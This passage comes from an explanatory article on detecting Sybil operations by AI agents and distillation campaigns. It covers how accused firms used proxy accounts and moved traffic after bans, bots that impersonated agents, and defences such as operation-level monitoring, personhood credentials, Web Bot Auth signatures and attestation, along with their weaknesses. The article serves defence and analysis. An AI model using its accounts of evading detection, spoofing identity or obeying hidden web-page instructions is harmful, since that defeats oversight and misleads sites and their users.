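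Anthropic also says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, which a company can do without an account. MiniMax reportedly set up a proxy service through a shell company. The service offers only models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which Anthropic takes as evidence that MiniMax built it to collect training data. If so, its customers may be honest people asking ordinary questions, and no detector could tell from their requests that MiniMax is saving the answers.

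Proxy services also use stolen API keys, the passwords that let software use a model. Banning an account whose key was stolen would punish its innocent owner, as it would have with the hijacked Facebook accounts that CopyCatch found. Cancelling the key would stop the thief without closing the account.

### The accusations and the replies

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of industrial-scale distillation, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), covers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). All except StepFun are also among the seven companies Anthropic accused. Johnson reports that cybersecurity experts at Google and elsewhere also describe Chinese companies buying thousands of accounts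 on black or grey markets.

China's commerce ministry called the US accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to the state news agency Xinhua in *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson said distillation was a common practice that American companies also used. That is true, and Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate, but the spokesperson's response does not address the charge that the Chinese companies used false accounts.

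Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the accusation against Alibaba for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment at the time. Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who attributed the accusation to anxiety about losing technological dominance. Three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime.

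Independent researchers raised a more serious objection in July, when they pointed to a lack of evidence for US claims that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic's September report gives more detail about Moonshot's accounts, but outsiders cannot inspect the metadata behind it. OpenAI offered no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot and told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons.

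Anthropic also has an interest in these accusations, because it competes with the companies it accuses and argues that their campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China. The agencies' advisory gives the accusations some support, though less if the agencies relied on the American companies' own findings. The evidence for large networks of false accounts is fairly strong, because several companies describe the same proxy market. Outsiders have less basis for judging which company was behind a particular network.

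### What a website sees

A website has neither the prompts nor the payment records that helped Anthropic. It can read the name a visitor's software gives, but software can give any name. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two cases from the security firm Cequence in which the name was false. Cequence sells software that detects such traffic, so it has an interest in showing that simpler checks fail.

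In one week of October 2026, attackers posing as a popular consumer AI agent visited an online marketplace 414,210 times to try stolen usernames and passwords. Every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error. The attackers made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents that Cequence counted in five industries that week. If genuine agents signed their requests, the site could have rejected requests that used the agent's name without a valid signature, but the attackers' behaviour was already enough to identify them.

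The other case began in September, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent. New automated traffic reached a telecom carrier's website and grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000 within three weeks. The visitors signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, read bills, checked what old phones were worth and put devices in shopping carts. They all presented themselves as ordinary desktop browsers.

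A browser update exposed them, because this traffic went from almost none to about 98 per cent on the new version in 48 hours, while the carrier's human customers took about two weeks to adopt it. One operator had apparently updated a whole fleet of cloud browsers.

The jump is good evidence that one operator ran the browsers, but it doesn't show how many customers they served. The visitors passed multi-factor authentication, so they were probably working for many real people, even though the software hid that it was automated. An office that updates 5,000 computers overnight could also produce a jump like this.

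The carrier's system scored more than 270,000 of the fleet's transactions as automated but not malicious, and the fleet kept using the site under monitoring. A strict ban on disguised automation would have blocked people who used an agent to read their phone bill.

No single technical trait identifies agents either. In June, Cequence (2026) wrote that agents send requests directly instead of running browsers, which defeats checks that need a browser to execute code, but the telecom fleet did run browsers. The *2026 State of AI Traffic and Cyberthreat Benchmark* (2026) from HUMAN Security, which also sells bot detection, points out that a shopping assistant and a fraud operation can behave the same way, browsing products quickly and completing a checkout.

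Cequence advises sites to watch what visitors do and save extra checks for payments, new payees and changes to who controls an account. In a mid-October sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85 per cent involved only reading pages or comparing products, while about one in seven, or some 40,000, involved booking, buying, signing in or managing an account. A site that follows this advice can let most agents in without working out who runs them.

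Behaviour can also reveal attacks that standard bot scores miss. At one consumer brand, behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days, and about 82 per cent of that traffic had scored too low for conventional bot detection to catch. Pogorelec gives no figure for genuine customers blocked by mistake.

### Making the operation the unit of detection

In *Operation-Level Security for the Swarm Era*, Stanley proposes that defenders look for operations instead of bad prompts or bad accounts. An operation is a single task that many agents, sessions and identities pursue together, often while hiding their connection. Most companies monitor single exchanges, and some follow one agent through a series of steps. Each exchange and each agent can look harmless even when the operation as a whole does harm.

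Stanley's example is a software company's support desk. An attacker sends many requests about locked accounts under different names and from different timezones, and each reads like an ordinary customer's problem. Some fail and others partly succeed. The attacker learns from them which approaches meet the least resistance, then concentrates on those.

Anthropic found a real operation of this kind behind a group of more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages under the names of invented people, while users paid to keep chatting. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and neither the payments nor the deceit was visible in any single exchange. Models from other companies suggested replies for hired workers and made pictures, so no single provider saw the whole scheme.

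Grouping accounts helps because weak evidence adds up. Suppose ordinary accounts send an average of b suspicious requests a day, and accounts in a campaign send c. If requests arrive independently, the total for N campaign accounts exceeds what N ordinary accounts would send by about

z = (c − b) · √(N / b)

standard deviations. With b = 2 and c = 3, one account gives z = 0.7, which is useless, since about a third of ordinary accounts send three or more on any given day. For 10,000 accounts, z is about 71.

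The calculation assumes that the defender already knows which accounts to group. It also shows only that the group is unusual, so 10,000 students with the same homework could get the same score.

Stanley suggests building the groups in stages. A company first puts records from its separate systems into a common format. Software then looks for accounts that take the same steps in the same order, move from exploration to attack at the same time, or change course together. It groups them into suspected operations, each with a confidence score that changes as new events arrive. A low score might lead only to closer observation, while a high one could trigger identity checks or slower service for the whole group. Every measure has to be reversible because the grouping may be wrong.

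Stanley thinks the strongest sign of central control is a coordinated response to resistance. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. This is much better evidence than MiniMax's move to a new model, which many honest customers would also make. A firm whose accounts were banned by mistake would normally complain to the provider, not resume the same work under thousands of other names.

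Even so, some accounts in Alibaba's other pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A system that groups accounts by infrastructure would merge the three companies into one operation. To separate them, the provider has to examine the requests in each account. Anthropic tries to attribute proxy accounts to particular organisations instead of banning them one at a time, but Stanley's article contains no test of how accurately a company can do this.

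### Records, sharing and mistakes

To find operations, a provider has to keep records across accounts for a long time. The campaign against OpenAI began at a low level more than three weeks before it rose sharply. A provider that deleted its records after seven days would have lost the beginning by then. Providers also have to keep information about the accounts they have closed to recognise an operator who returns after a ban.

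Such records can expose people who are not under suspicion. The requests that Chinese companies forwarded to Claude included names, email addresses, passwords and surveillance data about one individual. Many of the people who wrote these requests thought they were using Kimi or a DeepSeek model and had no relationship with Anthropic. The kind of metadata Anthropic used to identify particular DeepSeek researchers could also help a provider identify a dissident who uses a proxy because Claude isn't available in their country. Stanley warns that collecting enough detail to connect accounts can create an unmanageable privacy problem.

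Companies also need to share what they find, because operators split their work between different companies' models. Zhipu, for example, used another American company's model to solve security problems and Claude to grade the answers. Anthropic shares technical indicators, such as internet addresses and domains, with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. OpenAI gave information about its case to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Sharing an address reveals less about customers than sharing their conversations, and it may be enough for another company to start its own investigation.

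But an address can have many users, and one company's mistake can lock a customer out of several services. Shared lists can also make weak evidence look stronger. If a second provider bans an account only because it was on the first provider's list, the second ban does not independently confirm the first.

The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, unusually heavy use for the price of a subscription, and traffic on the scale of a large business. A company that starts several hundred agents on its first day could match all three. Some resellers of model access also remove information about their users, so a provider may be unable to tell a reseller's honest customers from a distillation campaign.

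Mistakes about operations also affect many accounts at once. If a detector wrongly flags one account in a fleet of 949 agents, the rest can keep working, but if it mistakes the whole fleet for a hostile operation, the company running the fleet loses all 949. Anthropic's February report gives no rate of mistaken bans, so outsiders cannot calculate the precision of its methods.

The agencies also advise providers that suspect distillation to alter their answers subtly, which would make the answers less useful for training. This could be worse than a ban for a wrongly suspected customer. Unlike someone who has been banned, the customer may not know that anything is wrong, and so may rely on the altered answers and never appeal.

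When Anthropic detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require the account's owner to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. An honest customer can pass this check and keep working, but a proxy service would need verified identities for thousands of accounts, though it could buy or steal some.

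## From 2024: tying agents to a distinct person or company

Anthropic asks for proof of identity when an account already looks suspicious. If every operator had to provide proof at the start, a site could count operators instead of agents. The 949 agents that searched the DNA data would count as one customer, and the group behind the 968 false accounts on X would have needed 968 separate proofs. The site would not have to infer from timing or wording that the same operator controls several accounts.

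*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that would tie an agent to a distinct person without revealing who that person is. The issuer, which could be a government, a company or a non-profit, gives each person at most one credential. Showing a passport to every website would also tie agents to distinct people, but it would end anonymity.

### How a personhood credential works

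The design assumes that AI systems cannot appear in person or break well-established cryptography. At enrolment, the issuer can check a passport, scan a body part such as the iris, or ask people it already trusts to vouch for the applicant. Adler and colleagues consider vouching weak evidence of uniqueness, because someone with two separate circles of friends might get a credential through each. Douceur's fourth lemma describes the same method, in which one entity presents a different identity to each group.

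A successful applicant creates a secret key and a matching public key, and the issuer adds the public key to a list of valid ones. The issuer can record that someone has enrolled with a particular passport without recording which key they registered. To open an account on a site, the holder sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that they have the secret key for one of the public keys on the list, but not which one.

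One person could still open a thousand accounts this way, so the holder also sends a *nullifier*:

nullifier = f(secret key, site)

The function f always gives the same result for the same key and site, and nobody can work out the key from the result. If the person tries to open a second account, the site recognises the nullifier. Another site gets a different nullifier for the same person, so the two sites cannot match their records, even with the issuer's help. Docs.rs' *world id primitives*, which documents the software for an existing system called World ID, describes a nullifier that also depends on the action. Buying a ticket and casting a vote on the same site would then produce different nullifiers.

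Adler and colleagues want several issuers, because a sole issuer would have too much power over who can take part online. But one person can enrol with each issuer, so if a site accepts k issuers and allows c accounts per credential, that person can open up to k · c accounts.

The credential limits the scale of deception but doesn't prevent it. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone can let an AI system use their one verified account for a scam. The victim couldn't use the credential to find out whom to sue, because it doesn't reveal a name. They also warn that a dishonest issuer could create fraudulent credentials, and that a hostile government could withhold them from dissidents.

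### AgentKit and the free searches

Adler and colleagues also suggest that people attach their credentials to their AI agents. A buyer on an auction site might have several agents make low offers so that the seller underestimates the item's value. If the agents had to carry proofs of their user's credentials, the site would detect that one person was behind all the offers.

They expect owners with nothing to hide to attach a proof voluntarily, which would make agents without one look suspicious. This could only work if most people had a credential. World, the largest system of this kind in 2024, had nearly 18 million verified people by March 2026, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. That is about 0.2 per cent of the world's population, so for now we can infer almost nothing about an agent's owner from the lack of a proof.

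World, formerly Worldcoin, is an identity network co-founded by Sam Altman, who also heads OpenAI. It enrols people by scanning their irises with a device called the Orb. Its AgentKit software lets them pass proof that they are a distinct person to their agents. Snow (2026) reports in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* that a person can register one or many agents under the same World ID. With AgentKit, each site is responsible for limiting what one person's agents may do in total.

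Exa's *World AgentKit*, the documentation of a search service that agents can use, describes one way to tie an agent to its owner. The owner registers the agent's wallet, a blockchain account, in a public registry called AgentBook and confirms the registration in World's phone app. When the agent requests a search, it signs a challenge from Exa with the wallet's key. Exa then looks up the wallet in AgentBook and gets a "humanId", a number that stands for the owner without naming them.

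Each person gets 100 free searches a month, which all their agents share. Once those run out, the agents have to pay, as do agents without a registered owner. A person with 949 agents gets the same number of free searches as a person with one, so Exa doesn't have to decide whether the 949 are a legitimate fleet.

This approach suits a company that can always sell more searches, but a concert hall has a fixed number of seats. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, a World engineer argues that agents with money could buy up scarce goods if payment were the only condition, so ticket sales also need a limit per person. World tested such a limit by offering 500 hats, one per verified person. Unchained reports that agents found the shop and placed the orders, that buyers in four countries claimed all 500 hats, and that using more agents did not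 entitle anyone to more hats. The test showed that the software could enforce the limit, but people have little reason to borrow someone else's identity to get a hat.

AgentKit also seems to give up some of the privacy that Adler and colleagues require. Exa's lookup uses only the wallet address, so any other site that looked up the same wallet would presumably get the same humanId. Exa and that site could then combine their records of one person's agents, though neither would know the person's name.

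### Two designs that register the owner

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents BAID, a system that keeps a public record of which agents belong to which owner. The owner first passes an identity check and gets a user number on a blockchain. Each agent's identifier combines separate fingerprints of its program and settings with the owner's number and a name. Anyone can look up an owner's number to see the agents registered under it.

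BAID also aims to prove that the owner is present and that the agent is running the registered program. For the owner, it turns a photo of the face into a list of 128 numbers and compares this with a stored list:

(v_captured · v_stored) / (‖v_captured‖ ‖v_stored‖) ≥ τ

The left side is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and τ is the lowest similarity that counts as a match. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the condition holds without revealing the face data. But satisfying the formula doesn't prove that the captured list came from a camera. Someone with a copy of the stored list could enter it twice and score 1, so the system would also need hardware that certifies that the photo came from a camera.

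Lin and colleagues measured BAID's performance but did not test it against Sybil attacks. On a computer with an Apple M1 chip, the face proof took 15 seconds to produce, and the proof for each exchange between the agent and the outside world took another 38 to 40 seconds. At that rate, a task with 100 exchanges would need more than an hour for the proofs alone. Checking a proof took less than a tenth of a second.

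Registering an owner used about 390,000 gas, the unit in which the Ethereum blockchain charges for computation, and registering an agent used about 508,000. One owner with 949 agents would need about 482 million gas, while a Sybil operator who registered a separate owner for each agent would need about 852 million, or 77 per cent more. That difference would not deter many attackers, so BAID's resistance to Sybil attacks depends on the identity check. Lin and colleagues give examples of what the check can prove, such as that the owner is over 18 or not under sanctions, but neither example shows whether the same person has already registered as another owner.

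*Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes the four-layer ABCD framework. The algorithmic layer (A) records a fingerprint of the model, the behavioural layer (B) checks whether the agent still acts like that model, and the cryptographic layer (C) gives the agent a key. The delegation layer (D) ties the agent to a responsible human for a limited time. The paper presents three theorems, on detecting a secretly swapped model, resisting Sybil attacks and impersonation, and enforcing the time limit.

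The framework realistically assumes that attackers can copy models and register valid identifiers at negligible cost. But its protection against Sybils is only as good as the human's own login, which it leaves to existing methods. These include simple decentralised identifiers, which anyone can create from a new key. If humans log in that way, an operator can invent a new owner for each agent as easily as Douceur's attacker could invent an identity.

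### Rented and stolen credentials

Lending a credential to a stranger is much like delegating it to an agent. In *From Scripts to Swarms*, Paolo D'Amico of Tools for Humanity, which develops World ID, explains that to delegate, the owner authorises an extra key that can present their proof but cannot change the World ID itself. This protects an owner whose agent misbehaves, but it would also protect someone who rented out their proof, since the customer could not take over the identity.

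Exa describes wallet registration as a one-time step. An operator could therefore pay 1,000 people to register wallets that the operator controls, and might not need their help again. Adler and colleagues foresee "authentication farms" of this kind, in which people verify accounts and then hand them over to AI systems. They propose making credentials expire soon or checking regularly that the original holder still has them.

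They also argue that a limit of one per person makes credentials expensive to buy, because sellers give up their only one. If renting a credential cost $5 a month and a model provider allowed one account per person, a campaign with 25,000 accounts, like the one Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, would cost $125,000 a month. Verifying that many accounts by text message at 10 cents each would cost $2,500 once. The higher price would put off many spammers, but probably not a large company that wants to copy a leading model.

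The five-dollar price is a guess, and the real one could be lower. World attracted many of its early users in poorer countries by offering them cryptocurrency for a scan. People who enrolled for the money and have no other use for the credential may be willing to rent it out cheaply.

When a site bans a stolen credential, it also bans the rightful owner. If owners can easily cancel and replace their credentials, a stolen one soon becomes worthless. So does a bought one, since the seller can take the money and then report a loss. But Adler and colleagues warn that very easy replacement could undermine the limit of one credential per person.

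### Companies and their fleets

Adler and colleagues use "person" only for human beings, so a company cannot hold a personhood credential. It could register its whole fleet under one employee, but the agents might lose their proof when that employee left. It could also divide the fleet among its staff. A marketing firm with 200 employees could then have 200 agents recommend the same product, each with a genuine proof from a different human, even though the recommendations would not be independent.

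The alternative is a verified-customer check, in which the provider asks for a company's registration documents and the names of its owners. Banks call this "know your customer". Unlike a personhood credential, the check reveals who the customer is, but many firms would accept this as part of an ordinary contract. The provider can then allow the firm as many agents as it needs.

However, one person can register many companies. If a provider allowed each company 1,000 accounts, the 25,000 accounts in the Alibaba campaign would need only 25 companies. Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company suggests that this would be feasible. A provider would therefore have to trace each customer to its ultimate owner, which works only if the ownership records are accurate.

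Even with honest records, the provider has to decide what counts as one operator. Two companies owned by the same investment fund may be otherwise unrelated, and two departments of one company may run unrelated fleets. In BAID's sample record, the agent's owner is the sales division of a laptop retailer. If divisions can register separately, a company with ten of them can appear as ten owners. It is also unclear whose face the system should check for a sales division.

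### Irises, passports and people without either

An issuer that relies on biometrics has to compare each applicant with everyone already enrolled. If one comparison in a billion wrongly matched two different people, a system with 18 million people enrolled would turn away about 1.8 per cent of genuine newcomers as duplicates, and the share would rise as more people joined. A stricter standard for a match would reduce these errors but let more people enrol twice.

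A database of body measurements is also an attractive target, because nobody can replace an iris after a leak. Snow reports that at least ten countries have banned or investigated World over privacy and data concerns. According to The Defiant, the High Court of Kenya ruled that World had collected Kenyans' biometric data illegally in 2023, and Spain ordered it to delete all the iris scans it had collected there.

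World responds, in a paper that Biometric Update quotes, that private proof of being human protects people from surveillance because it removes the need for more invasive monitoring. This argument has some merit, since the records Anthropic used to trace accounts to researchers revealed far more than a nullifier would. But it is about what websites learn, while the Kenyan and Spanish cases were about what World itself collected at enrolment.

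Passports avoid the iris scan but exclude people who don't have them. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document, and suggest offering several kinds of credential so that more people can get at least one. World's engineer told DefiLlama that future versions of AgentKit would also accept passports with a readable chip. With each added option, the system has to detect people who have already registered another way, or someone with two passports and an iris scan could count as three people.

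Enrolment also spreads slowly when people see little benefit. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up. A site that required World's credential today would lose nearly all its visitors, so Exa's approach of offering it as an option alongside payment is more realistic.

### Copies and deposits

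A credential can be unique to a person because each person has one body. An agent consists of a program, a model and some keys, and an operator can copy all of these very easily. If a site identifies agents by their program, 10,000 copies with different owners count as one agent. If it identifies them by their keys, one operator can make a single agent count as 10,000 by generating more keys.

Blockchain registries for agents show the problem with keys. The Defiant reports that the number of agents using ERC-8004, a standard for registering them, grew from 337 at the start of 2026 to nearly 130,000 by mid-March. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a later proposal to link such registrations, puts the number at about 200,000. Its author has one agent on three blockchains, with three identities and three reputation scores, and nothing in the registries proves that they belong to the same agent.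 An operator who wanted one agent to look like three independent ones could leave the registrations unlinked.

BAID's identifiers have the same weakness, because changing an agent's name produces a new identifier. But each identifier still contains the owner's number, so a site can count owners no matter how many agents each one creates. If nobody verifies the owners, the open problem from the survey *Toward Web 4.0* remains.

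The recurring fee in the earlier example cost an honest company as much as an attacker, but a refundable deposit could make it riskier to pass off many agents as independent. Suppose an owner has to put down ten dollars for each agent and gets it back unless the agent breaks the rules. An honest company with 949 agents ties up 9,490 dollars and, at 5 per cent, gives up about 475 dollars a year in interest. An attacker with as many agents gives up the same interest and also loses the 9,490 dollars if caught.

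But somebody has to catch the attacker, and deposits don't make that any easier. The survey's formal model describes rewards and penalties as

reward = E(agent, transaction, state before, state after)

where the two states are the contents of the blockchain before and after the transaction. This works for an agent that exceeds its spending limit, because the breach appears in the record. A secret common owner appears in none of the four inputs, so two agents with the same owner would receive exactly the same treatment as two strangers' agents. The site would have to detect the connection by other means before taking the deposits. If it had a 5 per cent chance each year of wrongly taking the honest company's money, the company's expected cost would double.

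Some blockchains avoid the question by giving votes in proportion to the money staked. Splitting 10,000 dollars among 1,000 agents then brings no more votes than leaving it with one, so Sybil identities are useless. But the vote no longer measures how many people agree, and a rich operator can win it without deception. The survey mentions known takeover risks on networks that use a version of this system, including Steem and TRON.

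### What a misuse monitor would learn

If a site sees n credentials from k issuers that enforce their limits, those credentials were issued to at least n / k people. For accounts that carry a credential, the site can use this minimum instead of guessing from similar timing or wording. With such credentials, Moltbook would have seen at once that its 1.5 million agents belonged to far fewer people. But the people who enrolled may not control the agents. A thousand credentials from one issuer could belong to a thousand independent users or to a thousand people who rented theirs to the same operator.

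In the earlier example, the platform's detector flagged 12,000 accounts from legitimate fleets along with 900 Sybils. The platform could exempt fleets that named their operator if it verified that the operators existed and were distinct. But an operator with rented credentials would also pass this check, and an automatic exemption would then shield its Sybils from further scrutiny. The platform would do better to use the credentials to group accounts by owner and keep monitoring what each group does.

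Privacy protections also limit what providers can learn from each other. Under Adler and colleagues' design, a person banned by OpenAI would look like a new customer to Anthropic, because the two companies would see different nullifiers for that person. An identifier that stayed the same across providers, as AgentKit's humanId appears to, would let them share the ban, but it would also let them combine their records on everyone else.

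The result also depends on whose credential an agent presents. The cloud browsers that visited the telecom carrier seemed to have one operator and many customers. The carrier would see thousands of distinct people if each browser presented proof that its customer was a distinct person, but only one firm if the browsers presented the operator's company certificate. It would need the customers' proofs to limit purchases per person, and the firm's certificate to know whom to call when the software went wrong.

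Neither would show whether anyone meant harm. The company behind the dating apps that had Claude write 2.36 million messages might have passed a customer check with accurate documents. Anthropic would then have known which company was sending the requests, but would still have had to examine the operation to discover that the people in the profiles did not exist.

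## From 2025: signed requests and attested agents

After a company proves its identity, its agents still have to show each site they visit that they belong to it. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with the instance could look up its safety certificates or find out whom to contact after an accident. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues added a record of permission, in which a user would sign a statement that a particular agent may act for them within certain limits.

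Under the first proposal, each of the 949 agents that searched the DNA data would have had its own identifier. A site could find Sybils only if the information behind each identifier reliably showed who operated the agent.

296Web Bot Auth, which websites have begun to use, is a simpler scheme that identifies the service sending a request but not the instance or user. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, set up a working group that October. The group was due to submit finished specifications by 30 April 2026, according to its history in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*. It adopted its first draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), only on 1 September. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

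### A signed request

Automated programs have long identified themselves to websites by a name in each request, which anyone can copy, or by an internet address, which a cloud company may later rent to someone else. Web Bot Auth adds a digital signature. The service that runs the agent creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one in a *key directory*, a file at a fixed location on its domain. Only the holder of the private key can produce a signature, which anyone can check with the public key.

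Suppose a travel assistant asks an airline's website for a page of flights. In simplified form, its request contains:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Request | GET /flights/lisbon | Names the page |
| Host | airline.example | Names the site |
| Signature-Agent | assistant.example | Shows where to find the key directory |
| Signature-Input | Covers Host and Signature-Agent; created 12:00:00; expires 12:01:00; key NFcW…; tag "web-bot-auth" | Lists what the agent signed, when, and with which key |
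| Signature | A long string of characters | Lets the site check all of this |

The agent writes out the parts of the request that the signature will cover, here the site's name and the address of the agent's own directory, together with the details in Signature-Input. It then signs that text with its private key.

The airline's server reads the Signature-Agent field and fetches the directory from assistant.example over a secure connection, unless it already has a recent copy. It finds the key identified in Signature-Input, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, and uses the key to check the signature against that text. The check fails if anyone has changed the site's name or the directory's address along the way, or if it is after 12:01.

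Sometimes the server can't complete the check, for example because the directory is offline. Meunier and Major recommend keeping such requests separate from those with a bad signature. Otherwise, a brief outage at one company could make all its agents look like impostors.

The server also has to store the address each key came from. If it stored only the keys, an attacker could introduce a key under attacker.example, then use it to sign a request that names assistant.example. The server would find the key in its store, skip the download and attribute the request to the travel assistant. The assistant's operator could not prevent this by changing its keys, because the server would never download the operator's directory.

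Jonathan Hoyland pointed out at a working-group meeting that anyone can copy another service's public key into their own directory, according to IETF minutes (2025). The copier still can't sign anything with that key. The September draft also requires every agent to sign the address of its own directory, so the copier can't pass off the other service's requests as its own.

### Replay and stolen keys

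The signature in the example covers the site but not the page. For one minute, anyone who obtains it can attach it to a request for any other page on the airline's site, including one that submits a form. It would not work on a bank's site, because it covers the airline's site name. The secure connection hides the signature from eavesdroppers, so it would most likely leak from a server that relays the traffic or from a log file.

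An agent can prevent some of this by signing the page's address as well. Unless the agent also signs a hash of the form's contents, someone could attach its signature for an order of one ticket to an order for fifty. Meunier and Major made this hash optional because most automated requests only read pages, and because computing it would force agents to hold back data they could otherwise stream.

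They recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Rijo reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it doesn't check whether it has seen a signature before. A thief would have up to 1,440 times as long to use a signature that lasts a day as one that lasts a minute.

A stricter site can demand a *nonce*, a random number that it accepts only once. But if the airline has servers in 50 cities, they all need an up-to-date record of the numbers already used, or a thief could use the same number in every city.

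A stolen private key does more damage, since the thief can use it to sign new requests. The operator can remove the matching public key from its directory, but has no way to tell sites to stop accepting it immediately. If sites may keep a copy of the directory for a day, as in Meunier and Major's example, a key removed at noon could still work at some of them until noon the next day.

### What a valid signature proves

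A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at a particular address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major write that it shows neither who operates the agent nor whether the agent is benign. They add that an agent can abandon one address and set up another, which the protocol is not designed to prevent. The protocol is meant for honest services that want sites to recognise them.

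A company with 949 agents can have all of them sign under one address, so a site can set one limit for the whole fleet. The address stays the same when the company moves its agents to a different cloud provider.

Sites can also use signatures to block requests that impersonate known agents, such as those from attackers who used a consumer agent's name to test stolen passwords. But this works only if the real agent signs every request. Google signs only some of its agent's requests and calls the system experimental, so a site can't yet conclude that an unsigned request in that agent's name is fake.

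Signatures do not limit how many identities someone can create, because a new address is nearly as easy to create as a new key was in Douceur's model. A domain owner can set up thousands of subdomains for free, each with its own directory. In one version of the Signature-Agent field, even two files on the same domain count as separate identities.

Honest operators use such addresses too. Cloudflare's public list of bots includes one of the company's own programs, whose directory is on a subdomain with a random-looking 36-character name, and a Sybil operator could generate 968 such subdomains as easily as one.

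A site could count registered domains instead. If a domain costs ten dollars a year, 968 identities would cost 9,680 dollars, about a hundred times as much as verifying that many X accounts by text message. This would deter some spammers, but probably not a government. Counting domains would also treat unrelated customers of a hosting company as one identity if the company gives each of them a subdomain.

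Many operators can also share one address. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, which runs browsers for other companies' agents, signs their traffic with a single service key, though Amazon plans to introduce separate keys for customers. A Sybil operator who rented 500 of these browsers would have a valid signature on every request, under the same address as Amazon's honest customers. A site that blocked the address would block the honest customers too.

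Cloudflare now offers a partial remedy, a "Hashed User ID" that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent, according to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026). But an operator with 500 accounts at the agent service would presumably have 500 of these IDs.

Agents that want to pass as people can leave their requests unsigned. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of ways to recognise browsing agents, considers voluntary schemes such as Web Bot Auth ineffective for this reason. Such a scheme would not have made it easier to find the fleet that disguised itself as ordinary desktop browsers at the telecom carrier. A site also can't treat a missing signature as suspicious, because most requests, including those from people's own browsers, are unsigned.

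### Checking the operator

With Web Bot Auth alone, the service behind an agent vouches for itself. An *attestation* is a statement that an agent, its operator or its software has some property, signed by a party the site trusts. That party, the *attester*, checks the property before signing.

A registry could fill this role for operators. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that each service publish a "card" with its name, contact details, purpose and expected number of requests. The card can also state whether a user triggers the visits or the program crawls sites on its own. Anyone can publish a registry, which is a list of the cards' addresses.

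A site could use the card to judge whether a fleet is behaving as announced. If a company declares an average of ten requests a second and a maximum of 100, the site doesn't need to investigate a burst of 80 requests a second, but it might need to investigate if that rate continues.

But the service writes its own card, and Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious actors may claim properties that aren't theirs. If a card falsely names a well-known airline as its owner, a valid signature shows only that the holder of the key wrote the card. The registry has to compare the claim with an outside record, and even then a shell company with genuine documents could pass.

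Cloudflare's own list involves more checking. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires a bot to identify itself honestly and not abuse its access. Since October 2026 the company has also checked continuously whether listed bots follow sites' instructions, for example by slowing down when a site tells them they have sent too many requests. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) explains that the company added these checks because identity alone doesn't guarantee responsible behaviour. The checks can catch a crawler that overloads a site, but they are unlikely to catch 500 agents that follow the site's instructions while posing as separate customers and recommending the same product.

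### Checking the software

Some processors can *measure* the software they run. When a program loads, the chip computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key protected by the hardware. A site that knows the genuine program's hash can check whether the signed hash matches. If an operator had removed a built-in limit on requests, the hash would be different. The chip's manufacturer acts as the attester, since the site relies on the manufacturer to vouch that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

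Attestation can fail if someone with physical access to the machine extracts the key, because they can then sign any hash. Even if the chip is sound, the hash only describes the program as it was when loaded. An agent that later follows hidden instructions on a web page will still have the same hash. If the agent sends its prompts to a model on another company's computers, the hash doesn't cover that model.

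*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that a simple script can use an authenticated agent's identity. A site meant to admit only agents driven by a language model therefore needs a separate test for whether a model is taking part.

Measurements are also of little use for counting operators, since all copies of a program have the same hash, whoever owns them. An operator can't copy a chip, so the chip's own key could be used to limit identities, but one server can run hundreds of agents, and a strict limit per chip would shut out most honest fleets. An operator could also rent a different server every hour and register a new identity on each, much as Douceur's attacker passes one test after another with the same resources.

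### Checking the permission

South and colleagues' design gives the site three signed records: one of the user, one describing the agent, and one in which the user authorises the agent to do certain things. The design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one site with an account from another.

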